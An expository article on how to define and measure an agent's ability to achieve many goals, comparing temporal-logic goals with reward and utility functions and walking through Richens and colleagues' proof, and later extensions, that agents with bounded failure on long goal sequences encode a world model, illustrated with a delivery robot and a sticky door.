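# Measuring an agent's ability to achieve many goals: temporal logic specifications and utility functions

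## Agents, goals and success: the terms needed

An agent is general, in one sense, if it can achieve many different goals in the same environment. A robot that can deliver, patrol and recharge on request is more general than one that can only deliver. Measuring such an agent, or proving something about it, requires a definition of a goal and a way to score success. There are two families of definitions. In one, a goal is a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing how events unfold in time, and the score is the probability that the formula comes true. In the other, a goal is a reward or utility function, and the score is an expected value.

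Theorems about agents depend on how goals and failure are defined. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent with bounded failure on a large enough set of temporal-logic goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. A different set of goals or measure of failure would need its own proof.

The phrase "utility function" has two senses, and several disputes depend on the difference between them. In the narrow sense it is a Markov reward, which assigns a number to each step, and these numbers are usually summed with a discount. In the wide sense it is a trajectory utility, which assigns one number to a whole course of events. A temporal-logic formula is a utility function in the wide sense, with value 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false.

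### The environment and the agent

As an example, a delivery robot works in a building with a mail room, an office, a charging room and a corridor that connects them. At each time step, the robot tries to move to a neighbouring room or waits. The office door sticks from the corridor side, so an attempt to enter the office succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot in the corridor. All other moves always succeed.

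This building is a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states (here the rooms), a set of actions, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that only the present state and action affect what comes next, so three failed attempts at the door don't make the fourth more likely to work. The process has no reward, but adding a reward function and a discount factor turns it into a Markov decision process, the usual setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Richens and colleagues also assume that the process is finite, that its probabilities stay constant, that the agent has at least two actions, and that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The building meets all these conditions.

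A trajectory is the full, infinite sequence of states and actions, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). A history is the finite part of a trajectory from its start to the current state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A goal-conditioned policy takes the history and a stated goal and returns the next action, so one policy can cover many goals. Given the same history, the robot in the corridor heads for the office if the goal is a delivery and for the charging room if the goal is to recharge. Richens and colleagues consider deterministic policies, while Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, allows policies that return a probability for each action.

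### Goals as formulas

Linear temporal logic goes back to *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), in which Pnueli adapted an existing logic of tense to prove computer programs correct. He was mainly interested in programs such as operating systems, which run without end and have to answer every request, but his general framework also covered programs that drive robots.

A formula starts from atomic propositions, which are true or false at a single moment. Let "office" stand for "the robot is in the office", and likewise for the other rooms. Formulas combine these with the ordinary connectives not (¬), and (∧), or (∨) and implies (→), and with four temporal operators:

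- ○φ (next): φ holds at the next step.
- ◇φ (eventually): φ holds now or at some later step.
- □φ (always): φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ (until): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

*Learning Representations Through Contrastive Neural Model Checking* (2025) defines the until operator, U, by saying that a trajectory satisfies φ U ψ if there is some step l such that the trajectory from l onwards satisfies ψ, and the trajectory from each earlier step onwards satisfies φ. A trajectory on which φ holds forever but ψ never does therefore fails the formula. If ψ already holds at step 0, the formula is true whether or not φ ever holds. Two of the other operators can be defined using U, with ◇φ short for "true U φ" and □φ short for ¬◇¬φ.

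Suppose the robot sets out from the mail room and the door sticks once.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4, 5, 6, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | mail room | corridor | corridor | office | office |
| Action | go to corridor | try office door | try office door | wait | wait |

The formula ○○office means "the robot is in the office two steps from now". It is false at step 0 because the robot is still in the corridor at step 2.

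The formula ¬charging U office means "stay out of the charging room until you reach the office". The robot first reaches the office at step 3. At steps 0, 1 and 2 it is in the mail room or the corridor, so ¬charging holds at each of them, and the formula is true.

The formula ◇□office means "at some point, be in the office for good". The robot starts in the mail room, so □office is false at step 0, and it is also false at steps 1 and 2. From step 3 onwards the robot is always in the office, so □office is true at each of those steps and ◇□office is true of the whole trajectory.

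The last verdict relied on a trajectory that never ends, but a real robot's log is finite. One convention, which *Names Don't Matter* (2026) follows, writes an infinite sequence as a finite opening plus a part that repeats forever, such as the column of waiting in the table. The other convention changes the logic so that formulas are evaluated on finite sequences. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) uses it because its training episodes stop at a fixed step. Under this convention, ○φ is false at the last position for every φ, because there is no next step. The two conventions can give different verdicts on the same robot. If the log stops at step 3, the finite convention makes ○office false at that step although the robot is in the office. It also makes ◇□office true just because the last entry is the office, even if the robot was about to leave.

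Short formulas can express many of the tasks researchers train agents on. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) match several of the patterns below to standard reinforcement learning problems. For example, they match driving a car up a hill to reaching, and balancing a pole to avoiding.

| Kind of task | Formula | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
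| Reach | ◇office | Get to the office at some point |
| Avoid | □¬charging | Never enter the charging room |
| Sequence | ◇(office ∧ ◇mail) | Get to the office, and afterwards to the mail room |
| Stabilise | ◇□office | Get to the office and stay there |
| Avoid until done | ¬charging U office | Keep out of the charging room until the office |
| Respond | □(mail → ◇office) | After every visit to the mail room, get to the office |

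The last row is Pnueli's notion of eventuality, the property he wanted of an operating system that receives requests.

A formula is true or false of one trajectory, but a policy can produce many trajectories because the door is unreliable. The score of a policy on a formula is therefore the total probability of the trajectories that satisfy the formula. Suppose the robot goes straight to the corridor and tries the door until it opens. This policy satisfies ○○office with probability 0.8, since the first attempt has to work. It satisfies ◇office with probability 1, because the chance that the first k attempts all fail is 0.2 to the power k, which approaches 0 as k grows.

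### Goals as rewards and utilities

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility its classic foundation in the 1940s. They showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function. Dovetail's *Ideal agent*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, notes that this theorem describes a collection of independent choices and does not cover behaviour over time. For an agent that acts over many steps, one still has to decide whether to assign utilities to individual steps or to whole trajectories.

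A Markov reward attaches them to steps. It is a function R(s, a, s′) that gives a number for each transition. The discounted return of a trajectory is the sum

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so that later rewards count for less. The score of a policy is its expected return, the average of G over the trajectories that the policy can produce, weighted by their probabilities.

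Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 each time it passes from the corridor into the office, and γ is 0.9. On the trajectory above, the door opens on the transition from step 2 to step 3, so the return is 0.9², or 0.81. A robot that tries the door until it opens and then stays in the office has an expected return of about 0.88. If it first idles in the mail room for ten steps, its expected return drops to about 0.31, but its probability of satisfying ◇office remains 1. The two scores rank these policies differently because ◇office doesn't depend on when the robot reaches the office.

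A robot that keeps entering and leaving the office forever has an expected return of about 4.19, far above that of the robot that delivers once and stops, because the reward is given for each entry regardless of earlier ones. The designer probably wanted only one delivery. One could fix this by adding "has already delivered" to the state description.

A trajectory utility makes the repair unnecessary. It is any function f that assigns a number to a whole trajectory, and a policy's score is the expected value of f. Let f be 10 if the robot enters the office exactly once and 0 otherwise. The robot that delivers and stops then has an expected utility of 10, and the one that goes in and out forever has an expected utility of 0.

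*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) sets out these definitions side by side. Discounted return is one trajectory utility. A temporal-logic formula is another, and its expected value is the probability that the formula comes true. Temporal-logic goals are therefore utility functions in the wide sense of the term. Whether they can also be expressed as utility functions in the narrow sense depends on which goals a Markov reward can capture. The wide sense allows arbitrary functions of trajectories, which Subramani and colleagues regard as intractable to optimise in general.

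### Four choices in a definition of general ability

A definition of an agent's general ability must specify the set of goals, how to score the agent on each goal, how to compare that score with the best possible agent's, and how to combine the scores across goals.

Whether an agent counts as capable depends partly on which goals are in the set, and this is easy to overlook. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues build their set from goals to be met now, next or eventually, combined into ordered sequences and either-or choices between sequences. The set does not include "Never enter the charging room", so a robot could count as capable by their definition with no proven ability to stay out of a room for good. They say they wanted a simple class of goals, not a complete account of goal-directed behaviour. A smaller set can also be enough for a given purpose. Their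 proof needs only a small part of the set, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) derives the same kind of conclusion from less general agents.

The score on a single goal is either a probability of success or an expected value. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1 for every goal, but rewards have no natural scale. Multiplying a reward function by 100 does not change the ranking of policies, but it makes every return 100 times larger, so that goal would dominate a sum over goals.

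A raw score is also hard to interpret without knowing what was possible. Because of the door, no robot can satisfy ○○office from the mail room with a probability above 0.8, and it would be odd to blame the robot for that limit. Definitions therefore compare an agent with the best achievable score. Regret is the gap between the best achievable expected value and the agent's own. Normalised regret divides that gap by a stated range of values, so that tasks with different scales can be compared. Richens and colleagues instead use a failure rate δ, which bounds the fraction by which the agent's probability of success falls short of the best possible. If the robot heads for the door only three times in four, it satisfies ○○office with probability 0.6, so its regret is 0.2 and its shortfall as a fraction is 0.25.

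On hard goals, the difference (regret) and the ratio (fractional shortfall) can give very different results. Suppose the goal is to enter the office on twenty separate visits without the door sticking once. The best possible robot succeeds with probability 0.8 to the power 20, about 0.012. A robot that never leaves the mail room has a regret of only 0.012, which looks excellent, but its fractional shortfall is 1, the worst possible value.

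"Best possible" also depends on which policies the agent is compared with. Richens and colleagues compare it with every policy that can use the history, whereas Subramani and colleagues consider only stationary policies, which choose actions based on the current state alone. Suppose a robot's goal is to visit the office and then the charging room, without visiting the charging room first. A robot that remembers where it has been can do this with probability 1. A stationary robot has to behave the same way in the corridor before visiting the office as after. If it tries the office door 90 per cent of the time and otherwise turns to the charging room, it succeeds with probability 0.88. At 99 per cent it succeeds with probability 0.99, but at 100 per cent it never recharges, so its probability of success is 0. There is therefore no best stationary policy to compare the agent with, because there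 is always a better one. Dovetail raises a similar worry that there may be no computable agent that comes closest to an ideal but uncomputable one.

Finally, a definition has to combine many comparisons into one overall judgement. Suppose that, across twenty goals, one robot falls short of the best by 10 per cent on each, while another is perfect on nineteen and fails the twentieth completely. The second robot is better on average, with a mean shortfall of 5 per cent against 10, but its worst shortfall is 100 per cent against 10. The average also requires a weight for each goal. If goals are weighted by how often they are requested, and the failed goal makes up half of all requests, the second robot's mean shortfall rises to 50 per cent.

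Richens and colleagues state their theorem for the worst case, meaning that the bound must hold for every goal in the set. This is a severe requirement, as their own experiments show. They trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth (the number of subgoals in a sequence) and every amount of training data they tried, the agent failed completely on some goals. All of these agents were therefore equally bad by the worst-case measure, but their average performance differed, and more training data enabled an agent to keep its mean shortfall low on longer sequences of subgoals. Zhu defines the aim for a generalist agent as an average, the expected total reward over a range of tasks and environments.

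### New goals and new environments

Zhu's average covers variety in both goals and environments, which other work treats separately. Task generalisation is competence at new goals in an unchanged environment, while domain generalisation is competence when the environment changes. Asking the delivery robot for the first time to visit the office and then return to the mail room tests task generalisation. If a carpenter rehangs the office door so that it opens only three times in ten, or a new wall closes off the charging room, even an old request tests domain generalisation. The definition of Richens and colleagues concerns new goals only, so a robot that meets it in the original building is not guaranteed to be competent after such a change.

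In a fixed building whose door the robot already knows, the robot needs its history only to keep track of which subgoals it has completed, because past attempts at the door carry no information about the next one. Zhu notes that when the environment is unknown, past transitions help to identify how it works, even if the agent can see the current state in full. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.008 with the original door and 0.343 with the rehung one. A robot that initially considered the two doors equally likely should now assign a probability of about 98 per cent to the rehung one. For any goal with a time limit, that may be enough reason to try something else.

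## Bounded failure on sequences of subgoals: the definition of Richens and colleagues

AI researchers have long disagreed about whether an intelligent agent needs a model of its world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it does not, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep looking at it. Much later work takes a similar approach, including model-free learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour from experience without estimating transition probabilities. Some agents trained this way handle a wide range of tasks. Richens and colleagues wanted to settle by proof whether such agents can avoid learning a model. They needed to define a general agent purely by what it achieves, so that the definition did not assume the answer.

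### Goals built from now, next and eventually

A single goal in their definition consists of a target and a time. The target is a set of state-action pairs, so "wait in the office" can be a goal as well as "be in the office". The time is now (the current step), next or eventually.

To complete a sequence ⟨φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ⟩ of single goals, the agent must achieve these subgoals in order. The sequence has depth n. A composite goal joins sequences with "or", so the agent succeeds if it completes any of them. Its depth is the depth of its longest sequence, and its width is the number of sequences. For the delivery robot, "visit the office and the mail room in either order" is ⟨◇office, ◇mail⟩ ∨ ⟨◇mail, ◇office⟩, which has depth two and width two.

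Richens and colleagues wanted failure on one subgoal to count as failure on the whole sequence. They therefore translate ⟨◇corridor, ○office⟩, "get to the corridor, then be in the office on the next step", as ¬corridor U (corridor ∧ ○office), so that only the first arrival in the corridor counts. The more natural-looking formula ◇(corridor ∧ ○office) would let the robot try the office door repeatedly until it opens. If the door opens four times in five, a robot starting in the mail room can satisfy this lenient formula with probability 1, but the strict one with probability at most 0.8. The proof depends on the strict translation because it needs single attempts to count.

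Richens and colleagues left out deadlines such as "reach the office in exactly three steps", arguing that these demand a high degree of control. But their definition still allows some deadlines, because a target may be the set of all state-action pairs. For example, ⟨○anything, ○office⟩ is a valid sequence that means "be in the office two steps from now".

Richens and colleagues had practical reasons for using temporal logic. People mostly want AI systems to follow instructions, and an instruction is often an ordered list of states to reach and actions to take. Researchers already used temporal logic to specify tasks for robots and learning agents, and several groups had trained agents that attempt unfamiliar formulas without further training, so the definition describes a kind of system that exists. Scoring by probability also avoids having to choose a scale for rewards.

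### Competence instead of rationality

Let Ψₙ be the set of all composite goals of depth n or less. An agent with policy π meets the definition, with failure rate δ, if for every goal ψ in Ψₙ

P(ψ comes true under π) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability that any policy achieves).

If the best possible robot achieves some goal with probability 0.8, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The definition has two parameters, the failure rate and the maximum depth n, because real agents do worse than they could on a given goal and also lose track of long sequences of subgoals. It sets no requirement for goals deeper than n.

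The definition also assumes nothing about the agent's preferences or beliefs. Theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's require these to meet consistency conditions, which Richens and colleagues point out current AI systems violate. Richens and colleagues prefer to assume competence, which is easier to defend because we can measure it.

Measuring an agent on every goal in the set is impractical. The delivery robot has four rooms and five actions (a move to each room, or waiting), which makes 20 state-action pairs and about a million possible targets. With three choices of time for each target, there are about three million single subgoals before combining any, and far too many sequences of ten to test. The definition is therefore useful mainly as the premise of a theorem.

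### Theorem 1

Suppose an agent has failure rate δ on all composite goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1, in an environment that meets the conditions given earlier. Theorem 1 then guarantees that its policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability 0.3, such as getting through the office door after the carpenter has rehung it, the formula gives these limits on the error:

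| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The depth n matters much more than the failure rate δ unless δ is close to 1. For any δ below 1, the error in the model shrinks towards zero as n grows. Even an agent that is only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best possible agent must therefore have an accurate model, if it maintains that rate on long enough sequences.

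The factor P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half and vanishes when P is 0 or 1, so the policy reveals impossible and certain transitions exactly. For rare transitions, the bound can be larger than P itself. If P is 0.01, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.015, so the agent may behave as if the transition never happened. Richens and colleagues think this matches intuition, because an agent with limited ability needs to know the common transitions and must learn the rest only to perform better or achieve longer goals.

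Richens and colleagues compare the theorem with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning produces a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. The theorem covers the remaining case, in which a model is derived from a policy and its goals.

### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof gives a procedure for querying the agent. Suppose we want to know how likely the robot is to get through the rehung door. While the robot is in the mail room, we give it a composite goal that amounts to a choice between two bets on the door, each requiring N attempts at the door from the corridor.

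- **Few:** start by trying the office door from the mail room, which has no effect, and then get through the door on at most k of the N attempts.
- **Many:** start by waiting for one step, and then get through the door on more than k of the N attempts.

The opening action serves only to show which bet the robot has taken. The two bets require different opening actions, so the robot cannot pursue both, and a deterministic policy always makes the same choice when offered the same two bets.

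Each attempt uses two subgoals: first "eventually, be in the corridor and try the door", then either "next, be in the office" or "next, be anywhere else". The opening action adds one more, so N attempts give a depth of 2N + 1. For example, 5 attempts correspond to depth 11 and 50 attempts to depth 101. The letter n stands for depth in the theorem but for the number of attempts in the proof.

After the opening action, the robot has nothing left to decide that could help it. "Eventually" sets no deadline for returning to the corridor, and because a route exists from every room to every other, a competent robot gets back there with probability 1. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, the conference version of the paper, called this condition "irreducible", where the latest version has "communicating", but they explained it in the same way. Luck alone then determines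 how many attempts succeed, and that number, X, has a binomial distribution. With five attempts and a probability of 0.3, the chances are as follows:

| k | Few: X ≤ k | Many: X > k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | Many |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | Few |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | Few |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 | Few |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.002 | Few |

We now ask for the robot's opening action at k = 0, k = 1 and so on, and note the first k at which it takes the bet on few. An optimal robot switches at k = 1. This switching point, k*, is a median of the binomial distribution, and the median is never far from the mean N × P, so k*/N estimates P. Here the estimate is 0.2, an error of 0.1. With 50 attempts, an optimal robot switches at k = 15 and the estimate is 0.3, which equals P.

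A robot with a positive failure rate may switch too early or too late, but only when the two bets are close enough in probability. It can bet on few only if the probability of few is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and the same threshold applies to many. For δ = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.47. With 50 attempts, the probability of few is 0.45 at k = 14 and 0.57 at k = 15, so the robot still has to switch at 15. With δ = 0.5, it may switch anywhere from 14 to 16, and the estimate lies between 0.28 and 0.32. With δ = 0.9, these ranges widen to 11 to 19 and 0.22 to 0.38.

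These errors, at most 0.02 and 0.08, are well below the theorem's limits of 0.09 and 0.20 for the same cases. The theorem is looser because it has to hold for every P, N and δ. It relies on the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which limits how much probability any distribution can have beyond a given distance from its mean. The inequality implies that k* is within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of N × P. Dividing by N and replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the bound in the theorem.

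Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model. The same procedure works for every agent and environment that meet the assumptions. Its only input is the policy, so the questioner doesn't have to watch the robot make any attempts or look inside it. For 50 attempts, halving the range of k with each question takes about six questions instead of up to 50.

However, the questions are very large, because a composite goal is a list of alternative sequences and has to include every order in which successes and failures can occur. The two bets together contain 32 sequences for 5 attempts and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Depth, the only measure of complexity in the definition, does not reflect the number of sequences.

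### When the failure rate is small and the goals are long

Even at δ = 0, the bound in Theorem 1 shrinks only as 1/√n. This is pessimistic. An optimal agent switches exactly at the median, which is within one of N × P, so the error should shrink as 1/n. Richens and colleagues give a separate result for small δ and large n, in which the error scales as δ/√n plus a term of order 1/n.

They get this bound by replacing Chebyshev's inequality with the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far a binomial distribution can differ from a normal one. Near the middle of a normal distribution, cumulative probability rises almost in a straight line, so a small tolerance in probability allows only a small shift in the switching point. The shift is proportional to δ and to the spread of the distribution, which grows as √N, so dividing by N gives the δ/√N term. The 1/N term accounts for k being a whole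 number and for the difference between the binomial and normal distributions.

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, their explicit formula gives about 0.064 with 50 attempts, hardly better than the general bound of 0.068. With 500 attempts, it gives about 0.007, compared with 0.022 for the general bound. Nearly all of the 0.007 comes from the 1/N term, so at this failure rate most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the coarseness of the questions.

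### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound in Theorem 1 is infinite at n = 1, which could mean that agents with very short goals need no model, or only that the proof does not cover them. Theorem 2 resolves this for what Richens and colleagues call myopic agents, which pursue only goals of the form "next, be in one of these states". It shows that no procedure can extract any information about the size of a transition probability from a myopic agent, even an optimal one.

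An optimal myopic agent needs only a table that lists, for each current state and each set of target states, the action most likely to lead there. In an environment where all actions have the same effect, every possible table is optimal, whatever transition probabilities the actions share. Any table we observe could belong to an optimal agent in such an environment, so we can't rule out any value of P between 0 and 1 from the table.

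For example, a myopic delivery robot in the corridor that wants to be in the office on the next step should try the door. This is true whether the door opens four times in five or three times in ten, so we can't tell from the robot's choice which of these probabilities is correct.

Theorem 2 covers only goals for the very next step, not all goals of depth one. For example, "Eventually, be in the office" also has depth one, but an agent that achieves it reliably must at least know a route.

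### The experiment

The theorem assumes a bound on failure that holds for every goal, which trained agents are unlikely to satisfy. Richens and colleagues therefore tested whether the extraction still works when this assumption fails. In their random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, each state-action pair had at most five possible outcomes, so that reaching a given state took some navigation. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each length.

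They also used a simpler version of the extraction algorithm, with weaker guarantees but far smaller questions, each with a width of only two. It first determines whether the agent thinks success or failure is more likely on one attempt. It then has the agent choose between a long run of the more likely outcome and shorter runs of the other. For the rehung door, the robot might choose between ten failures in a row, which has a probability of about 0.028, and k successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.3, 0.09 or 0.027 for k = 1, 2 or 3. A good robot prefers the successes when k is 1 or 2 and the failures when k is 3. The algorithm therefore uses the halfway point, 2.5, and solves P^2.5 = (1 − P)^10 to estimate the probability of success, P, as about 0.28.

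Because every agent failed completely on some goals, Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about any of them. The extracted models were accurate all the same. The mean errors were:

| Depth of the questions | 500 steps of training | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

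The simpler questions help to explain how an agent with a good model can still fail totally on some goals. Suppose a robot believes that the rehung door opens with probability 0.33, when the true probability is 0.3, and has to choose between 100 failures in a row and 36 successes in a row. It picks the successes, which it estimates are slightly more likely. They are actually about 2,000 times less likely, so its shortfall is 99.95 per cent. An error of 0.03 in one probability can therefore bring the worst-case failure rate almost to 1. The same error hardly affects goals where the two options have very different probabilities, so the average failure rate can stay low.

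Richens and colleagues report that the mean error fell roughly as 1/√n, like the bound in the theorem. Here n is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its mean shortfall to 0.04 or less, so it measures the agent's ability rather than the depth of the questions. Asking the same agent deeper questions soon reduces the error very little. For agents trained for 10,000 steps, going from depth 100 to depth 600 reduced the error only from 0.032 to 0.031.

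The likely reason is that the extraction had by then recovered the agent's own estimates of the transition probabilities. Each agent was model-based, meaning it estimated these probabilities from its training data and planned with them, while the algorithm had access only to the agent's choices. Ten thousand steps spread over 100 state-action pairs give about 100 observations of each pair. If a typical outcome has a probability of around 0.2, an estimate from 100 observations is off by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the error that remained. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the algorithm can recover a model from behaviour alone, even when the agent is far from meeting the definition. It provides no evidence about whether a model-free agent acquires a model, because every agent in the experiment had one by design.

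### Is there no model-free path?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their conference poster, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues), has the stronger heading "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "model-free" means.

"Model-free" usually describes a method of training, and the theorem doesn't rule out any method of training. It holds for any policy that meets the definition, however the policy was produced. If a model-free learner became good enough at enough goals, one could therefore extract transition probabilities from its choices. One motive for model-free learning is that accurate models of complicated environments are hard to learn. But the theorem implies that any agent that meets the definition with a small failure rate on long goals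 must have acquired the information in such a model. The conclusion is sound if it is read as this narrower claim.

An agent can also meet the definition without using a model. A robot with an enormous table that lists the right action for every history and every goal up to depth 101 would meet it, and the questions about the door would yield an accurate probability. Yet the robot would do nothing that resembles predicting or planning, and the probability would appear nowhere in the table as a number. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They claim that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. In the conference version, they wrote that general agents "are" world models. They later changed this to "contain", which fits the result better in this respect.

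In any environment that meets the assumptions, sequences made only of "eventually" subgoals require the agent to know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. For example, a robot that knows the layout of the building but not how often the door sticks can still achieve every such sequence with probability 1, because it can keep trying until the door opens. The agent needs the probabilities when an attempt has to succeed at once and it must choose between alternatives with different chances of success. The goals in the proof require choices of this kind, and they are close to direct questions about the probability of one transition.

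Someone who thinks a general agent should be able to make such choices will find the theorem persuasive. Weighing alternatives is a large part of acting well under uncertainty, and Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either attempt a difficult repair or look for an engineer. But the theorem does not apply to a different definition, under which a robot is general if it eventually completes every errand. The lay summary of *General agents need world models* overstates the result when it says that agents "can't do things" without an accurate model of the task. By Theorem 2, an agent can be optimal at one-step goals without one, and the persistent robot delivers its mail without knowing the door's probability.

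Richens and colleagues also limit the theorem to agents that see the full state of the environment, and they leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, extend the result to partly hidden environments that can return to a starting point. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) criticizes the demand for the same failure rate on every goal. It starts from the view that general agents cannot perform uniformly well on all goals, and gives guarantees for individual transitions instead.

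The theorem also implies that if nobody can feasibly learn how an environment works, no agent can be guaranteed a low failure rate across all long goals there, though it may still do well on particular ones. Richens and colleagues expect that agents in such environments will have to learn as they act, only as fast as they can interact with the world.

If the agent meets the definition, one can obtain a model of its environment without access to its internal workings. Richens and colleagues hope that overseers could use such models to check the plans of systems they do not otherwise understand. Interpretability research, which looks for a model in a network's internal activity, has an advantage when the agent knows more than its behaviour shows. For example, an agent that has an accurate model but plans badly may fail the definition, and questions about its choices may then underestimate what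 it knows. The number of questions also grows quickly. Even the small test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, each of which needs its own series of questions. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

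## Weaker demands on the agent: fewer goals, random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 applies to an agent that never chooses at random, sees the full state of its environment and stays within a given failure rate on every composite goal up to some depth. Few real agents meet all these conditions. Many learning methods produce policies that randomise, most robots have imperfect sensors, and every agent that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely on some goals. If only such ideal agents needed a world model, the theorem would have little relevance to the systems people build. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes of Dovetail Research relaxes the conditions one at a time.

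### Agents that choose at random

In the proof of Theorem 1, the robot chooses between two bets on a door: that it will get through on at most k of N attempts ("few"), or on more than k ("many"). A robot that randomises might choose "few" 70 per cent of the time and "many" 30 per cent. Cifuentes finds the largest k at which the robot chooses "many" at least as often as "few", and divides that k by N to estimate the transition probability. This method requires the probabilities of the two choices, so someone who can only watch the robot act has to offer it each pair of bets many times to estimate them.

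Some robots that choose at random reveal nothing about the door. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin to choose its bet and then makes its N attempts. Exactly one of the two bets wins, so the robot succeeds with probability 1/2 at every k, whatever the door is like. Even the best robot succeeds with probability at most 1, so the coin-tosser always does at least half as well as the best. It has a failure rate of 1/2 on these questions, and it chooses in the same way for every door. Cifuentes's theorem therefore requires δ below 1/2, whereas Theorem 1 allows a deterministic agent any δ below 1.

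With a smaller δ, the robot can split its choices evenly only when the two bets are close. If δ is 0.2, it must achieve at least 80 per cent of the best possible probability. An even split succeeds half the time, which is enough only if the better bet wins with probability 0.625 or less. Beyond that, the robot must lean towards the better bet. Cifuentes illustrates this with a transition probability of 0.35 and 20 attempts:

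| k | Few: X ≤ k | Many: X > k | Which way the robot leans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Many |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.58 | Either |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Either |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | Few |

The largest k at which the robot leans towards many is therefore 5, 6 or 7, and the estimate is 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35. The theorem's limit on the error is

√(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

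This comes to about 0.23 in the example, about twice the 0.12 that Theorem 1 gives for a deterministic agent. As δ approaches 1/2, L grows without limit. At δ = 0.49, the robot has to favour the better bet only when that bet wins with probability above 0.98, and 20 attempts guarantee almost nothing. But 1,000 attempts still bring the bound down to 0.05. Randomising makes the model harder to extract, but it can still be extracted from an agent with any fixed δ below 1/2 if the agent's goals are long enough.

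Cifuentes compares this with algorithms that test whether a number is prime. A well-known randomised test uses elementary facts about arithmetic, while the deterministic one relies on deeper algebra. He suggests that an agent can likewise make up for some ignorance of its environment by using a mixture of strategies.

He attributes the threshold of 1/2 to the questions having only two options. If a question offered three bets and only one could win, a robot that picked one uniformly at random would fail two thirds of the time. Questions with more options might therefore provide some information about agents with failure rates above 1/2, though nobody has worked out how much.

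### Choices between two sequences

In their experiment, Richens and colleagues replaced the enormous bets on "few" and "many" with choices between two unbroken runs of outcomes. Each choice has a width of only two. Cifuentes proves how accurate this method can be.

Suppose we want to estimate P, the probability that the original office door sticks, which is actually 0.2. We first ask the robot to choose between the door sticking once and the door opening once. It chooses the opening, so P is at most a half. We then ask it to choose between runs of sticking and twenty openings in a row, which have a probability of 0.8 to the power 20, or 0.0115. The robot prefers one stick (0.2) and two sticks in a row (0.04) to the twenty openings, but it prefers the twenty openings to three sticks in a row (0.008).

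The second answer implies that P² is at least (1 − P)²⁰, so P is at least about 0.165. The third implies that P³ is at most (1 − P)²⁰, so P is at most about 0.209. If the robot had preferred the twenty openings even to a single stick, P would be below about 0.11, and Cifuentes would estimate it as 0.

These questions work well even with an imperfect agent. Each extra stick multiplies the probability of the run by 0.2, so the two options are rarely close enough for a small failure rate to change the answer. A deterministic robot with δ = 0.2 must give the same answers as an optimal one, because even the closest two probabilities, 0.008 and 0.0115, differ by 30 per cent. Someone who knows only that δ is 0.2 must allow for some mistakes, but this widens the range for P only slightly, to 0.159–0.215.

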